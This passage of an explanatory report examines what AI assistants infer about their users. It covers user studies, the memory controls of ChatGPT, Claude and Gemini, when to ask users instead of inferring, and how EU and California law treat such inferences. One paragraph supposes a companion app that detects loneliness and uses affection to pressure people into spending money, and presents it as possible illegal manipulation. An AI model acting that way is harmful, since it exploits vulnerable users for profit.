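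Monteiro and colleagues built the Reflective Layer, a tool that draws conclusions from people's ChatGPT histories, and showed its results to 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. The tool sorts conclusions into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, each participant picked one conclusion that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. One conclusion was missing, so the study covers 215.

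The 18 participants were more interested than upset, with average ratings of 4.33 and 1.67 on five-point scales. Their comfort with the conclusions averaged about 4, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Several said they would use such a tool to learn about themselves.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive conclusions that surprised them (average comfort 1.74) than with intrusive ones they had expected (3.17). One woman didn't dispute that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't realized that this could be inferred from her chats.

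Participants rated 77% of the conclusions as accurate, but they thought 23 of those 166 weren't useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember family matters. Another had brainstormed for an acting class and didn't want the system to record acting as an interest.

They also cared who would use the conclusions. The table shows average comfort out of 5.

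| Who uses the conclusion, and why | All conclusions | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Each row pairs one recipient with one purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. One participant found personalized ads less intrusive than an assistant that adapts its tone to the user, which is the opposite of the average rating.

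These averages are a rough guide at best because they come from 18 people, most of them daily users of AI. The participants had also agreed to let a research tool read their chats, so they may worry less about privacy than most people. Choosing half of the conclusions for their sensitivity probably pushed the results the other way. The conclusions also came from the researchers' tool, not from ChatGPT's own inferences.

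### Can people predict what a model will infer?

Telling users to be careful what they type would help only if they could tell which details reveal their personal traits. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 adults in the United States could do this. Each person read four short invented comments and judged which of eight traits, such as age, income or occupation, a language model could infer from each. A model could infer only one trait from each comment.

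Participants identified that trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

The researchers then revealed the trait and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. In one comment, the writer mentioned getting more respect from people for "driving them around", which suggested a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place. ChatGPT removed the mention of driving, and its rewrites worked 50% of the time. Those by Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, worked at most 24% of the time.

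Paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least successful. Replacing a detail with something vaguer worked better, as when a participant changed the name of a palace in Munich to "local ghost story spot". In ordinary use, people would probably do worse than 28% because nobody tells them which trait to hide, though they might try harder to protect their own secrets than an invented stranger's.

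### What each control stops

A control can stop the system from drawing a conclusion about the user, keeping it, using it in a reply or passing it on. Most existing controls prevent only one or two of these.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a message before sending it | The conclusion itself, if the user hides every clue | Any clue the user missed |
| Claude's default exclusion of sensitive topics | Keeping the conclusion in memory | Use of it within the same chat |
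| "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | Most later mentions | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Turning off personalization for one Gemini chat | Use of past chats and connected apps in that chat | Use of that chat to personalize others |
| Gemini's check before it phones someone for the user | Passing on details the user doesn't approve | Everything Gemini knows |

Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to correct false conclusions about them, restrict true ones they considered private, and have temporary ones expire. A single switch for memory can't do all this, and someone who turns it off because of one wrong conclusion also loses every useful one.

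### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

ChatGPT builds its memory summary by reviewing many past chats in the background. The summary can include what OpenAI's *Dreaming* calls "implicit preferences", such as a preference for local recommendations inferred from the fact that a user lives near San Francisco. Users can correct the summary, but it leaves out some details. Even when memory is off, OpenAI may still use personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

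Claude keeps a list of topics that users can open, edit or delete one by one. It doesn't store information about health, race, religion, politics or gender identity unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. Claude never stores some facts, including immigration status and criminal history, even on request. The default protects people who don't want a record of their health, but it also keeps Claude from remembering a gluten allergy when it plans next week's meals, which is Anthropic's example of why someone might opt in.

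Google added a memory summary to Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, and includes a history of changes. Google officially offers it only to adults in the United States who pay for an AI plan, though Keverenge could open it on a free account elsewhere.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
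|---|---|---|---|
| What users can see | A summary, and sources under some replies | Separate topics | A summary in categories |
| Sensitive details | Can enter memory if the user shares them | Left out unless the user opts in | Can shape replies if the user shares them |
| Deleting a chat | May leave a memory saved from it | Leaves memories made from it | Stops Gemini from using that chat to personalize |

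Deleting information often takes several steps. In ChatGPT, a user has to remove the saved memory, the original chat and any file or connected app that contains the same fact. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes telling Gemini to forget that she had two cats. Gemini could no longer give the number, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats.

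All three products can show inferences alongside facts the user stated, but none of the companies' help pages describes a label that separates the two or a figure for the system's confidence. A user who reads "interested in acting" can't tell whether they said so or the system inferred it from one piece of homework. ChatGPT's age setting is a rare case in which a product shows that a trait was inferred.

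None of the memory pages shows estimates that a model forms for one reply, such as "this person is in a hurry". Chen and colleagues tried to display such estimates in their dashboard. Google offers a simpler option, which lets users regenerate a personalized answer without personalization. Users still don't learn what Gemini assumed, but they can get some idea of how it affected the answer.

### Asking instead of inferring

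When an inference is doubtful, an assistant can ask the user instead. The user then knows what information the system has, which removes the surprise that made people uncomfortable in the Reflective Layer study. But questions take time to read and answer, so the assistant should ask only when the answer is worth more than that time.

In the earlier example of two users with the same question, thinking left the first 102 seconds better off on average and the second 12 seconds worse off. If half of all users are like the first and half are like the second, a system that always thinks gains an average of 45 seconds per question. A system that asks users first, and thinks only for those who need it, gains 51 seconds. Asking first is therefore worth at most 6 seconds of the user's time.

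| Users who need the thinking | Best choice without asking | Average gain without asking | Average gain with a free, honest answer | Most the question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Always think | 90.6 s | 91.8 s | 1.2 s |
| 50% | Always think | 45 s | 51 s | 6 s |
| 10% | Never think | 0 s | 10.2 s | 10.2 s |
| 1% | Never think | 0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |

If answering takes 8 seconds, asking is worthwhile only in the third row, where the two defaults are almost equally good. Asking is more useful when the answer applies to several questions, and in the second row, two would be enough to make it worthwhile. It therefore makes more sense to ask about lasting preferences, such as how long replies should be, than about one message. ChatGPT's thinking slider lets users state a preference before they are asked.

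The HorizonBench test in which two models did better once a sentence stated the user's new preference comes closest to comparing asking with inferring. But the researchers supplied that sentence, so the test doesn't account for the effort users spend answering questions or the chance that they don't know what they want. A proper trial would randomly assign people to an assistant that asks or one that guesses, then compare the results and the time each took.

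Asking users is a poor way to detect distress, because asking everyone would waste most people's time and someone in crisis may not answer. A system could first infer who seems distressed, then ask only them a question that is useful even if the inference is wrong, such as whether they would like to talk through the problem or get practical steps.

### The law in Europe and California

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that this includes opinions and assessments. A stored note that a user is "probably a beginner" is therefore very likely covered, even if it is wrong.

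The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their preferences, behaviour or health. It gives people several rights that apply to profiling, but doesn't ban it in general.

- **Access (Article 15).** People can get a copy of their personal data and learn what the company uses it for.
- **Correction (Article 16).** They can have inaccurate data corrected. This is easy to apply to a wrong birthday and hard to apply to "seems impatient".
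- **Objection (Article 21).** If a company relies on its own "legitimate interests", people can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They can always stop profiling for direct marketing.
- **Automated decisions (Article 22).** With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

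The right to object depends on the legal basis a company claims. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) relies on consent for Memory, and users can withdraw that consent at any time. It cites legitimate interests for other customization, including some use of past conversations, and for learning to route requests to the most suitable model. A European user could object to processing on that basis, but Google could argue that it has compelling grounds to continue.

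The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including to the rule on automated decisions, so parts of this could change.

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly includes inferences in its definition of personal information if a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour, abilities or similar traits. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them internally, though it needn't reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm. The right to deletion is narrower, covering information that a business collected from the consumer, which arguably leaves out conclusions the business reached by itself.

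California's newer rules on automated decision-making take effect for businesses in January 2027. They cover significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare, so they wouldn't normally apply to the style of a chatbot's reply.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates what AI systems do, whether or not they use personal data. Three of the practices it has prohibited since February 2, 2025 are relevant to models that infer what a user needs.

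1. **Manipulation.** A system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.
2. **Exploiting vulnerability.** It may not distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.
3. **Inferring emotions at work or in education.** This is prohibited except for medical or safety reasons.

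The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. These systems are legal outside workplaces and schools, but whoever uses one must tell the people exposed to it. They also count as high-risk, so they require safeguards such as risk management and human oversight.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for emotion recognition, which would have applied from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for biometric systems. The duty to inform people wasn't postponed and has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm COBALT.

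### Case one: a longer thinking time

If an assistant thinks for 30 seconds instead of five because a question is hard, it hasn't evaluated anything about the user, so this is probably not profiling. The GDPR still protects the user's message if the company can link it to a person.

If an assistant thinks longer because it has concluded that a user is patient or an expert, it is profiling that user. Users in Europe and California could ask to see such a conclusion if it is stored. But Article 22 of the GDPR would rarely apply, since a difference of 25 seconds is not a significant effect. The AI Act does not single out thinking time either.

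The harder case is a system that thinks less about some people's questions and gives them worse answers. If someone loses a benefit because a hurried answer misread the rules, the effect is significant, but the user made the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), however, the Court of Justice held that the earlier step of producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. It is unsettled whether that reasoning could extend to a thinking level, which has a much weaker link to the final decision. If the thinking level varied with ethnicity or disability, discrimination law might be a better route, but the user would first have to discover the difference, and no product shows how its thinking levels compare across groups.

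### Case two: a tone chosen from inferred distress

An assistant that infers a user is distressed and answers more gently is profiling that user. This may involve health data, which the GDPR allows companies to use only under stricter conditions, such as explicit consent. A guess that someone is suicidal probably counts as health data, while a guess that they are annoyed about a late train doesn't. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if it reveals a protected trait only indirectly, but it hasn't said how certain the inference has to be.

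The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and someone typing to a chatbot usually isn't. It may therefore be unclear whether a company can legally respond to distress without asking first, even though distress gives it the best reason to do so.

Under the AI Act, the same gentle reply to a distressed user could be treated differently depending on how the assistant detected the distress. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission says that inferring emotions from the content of written text doesn't involve biometric data, but inferring them from the way a person types does.

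| Evidence of distress | Does it count as emotion recognition? | At work or in education |
|---|---|---|
| The words the user typed | No, according to the guidelines | Allowed, according to the guidelines |
| The rhythm of their typing | Yes | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |
| The sound of their voice | Yes | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |

The guidelines aren't binding, and the prohibition on inferring emotions at work or in education doesn't itself mention biometric data, so a court could read it more broadly. It is also unclear whether giving a stressed employee gentler replies serves a "safety" reason or only makes the exchange more pleasant. Many current voice assistants process sound without first turning it into text, so they might respond to a trembling voice even if their makers never designed them to recognize emotions. The Act's definition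 refers to a system's purpose, so it may not cover them.

A gentler tone isn't manipulation in itself, but it could become illegal if, for example, a companion app detected loneliness and used affection to pressure people into spending money they couldn't afford. Proving a violation would require evidence of distorted behaviour and of significant harm. The rule on vulnerability might not protect a healthy adult in temporary distress, because it doesn't list such distress as a vulnerability.

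In both cases, access rights are hard to apply to guesses that nobody stores. The GDPR covers the processing, but a person who asks for a copy the next day may find that nothing remains. California's definition requires an inference drawn "to create a profile", and a guess that shapes one reply and disappears may not meet it. Under a 2024 amendment, personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it. This helps with what a model has memorized but doesn't clearly cover an estimate that lasts a few seconds. Access rights therefore work better for stored profiles, which products already partly show, than for the brief guesses that affect a reply's tone or thinking time.
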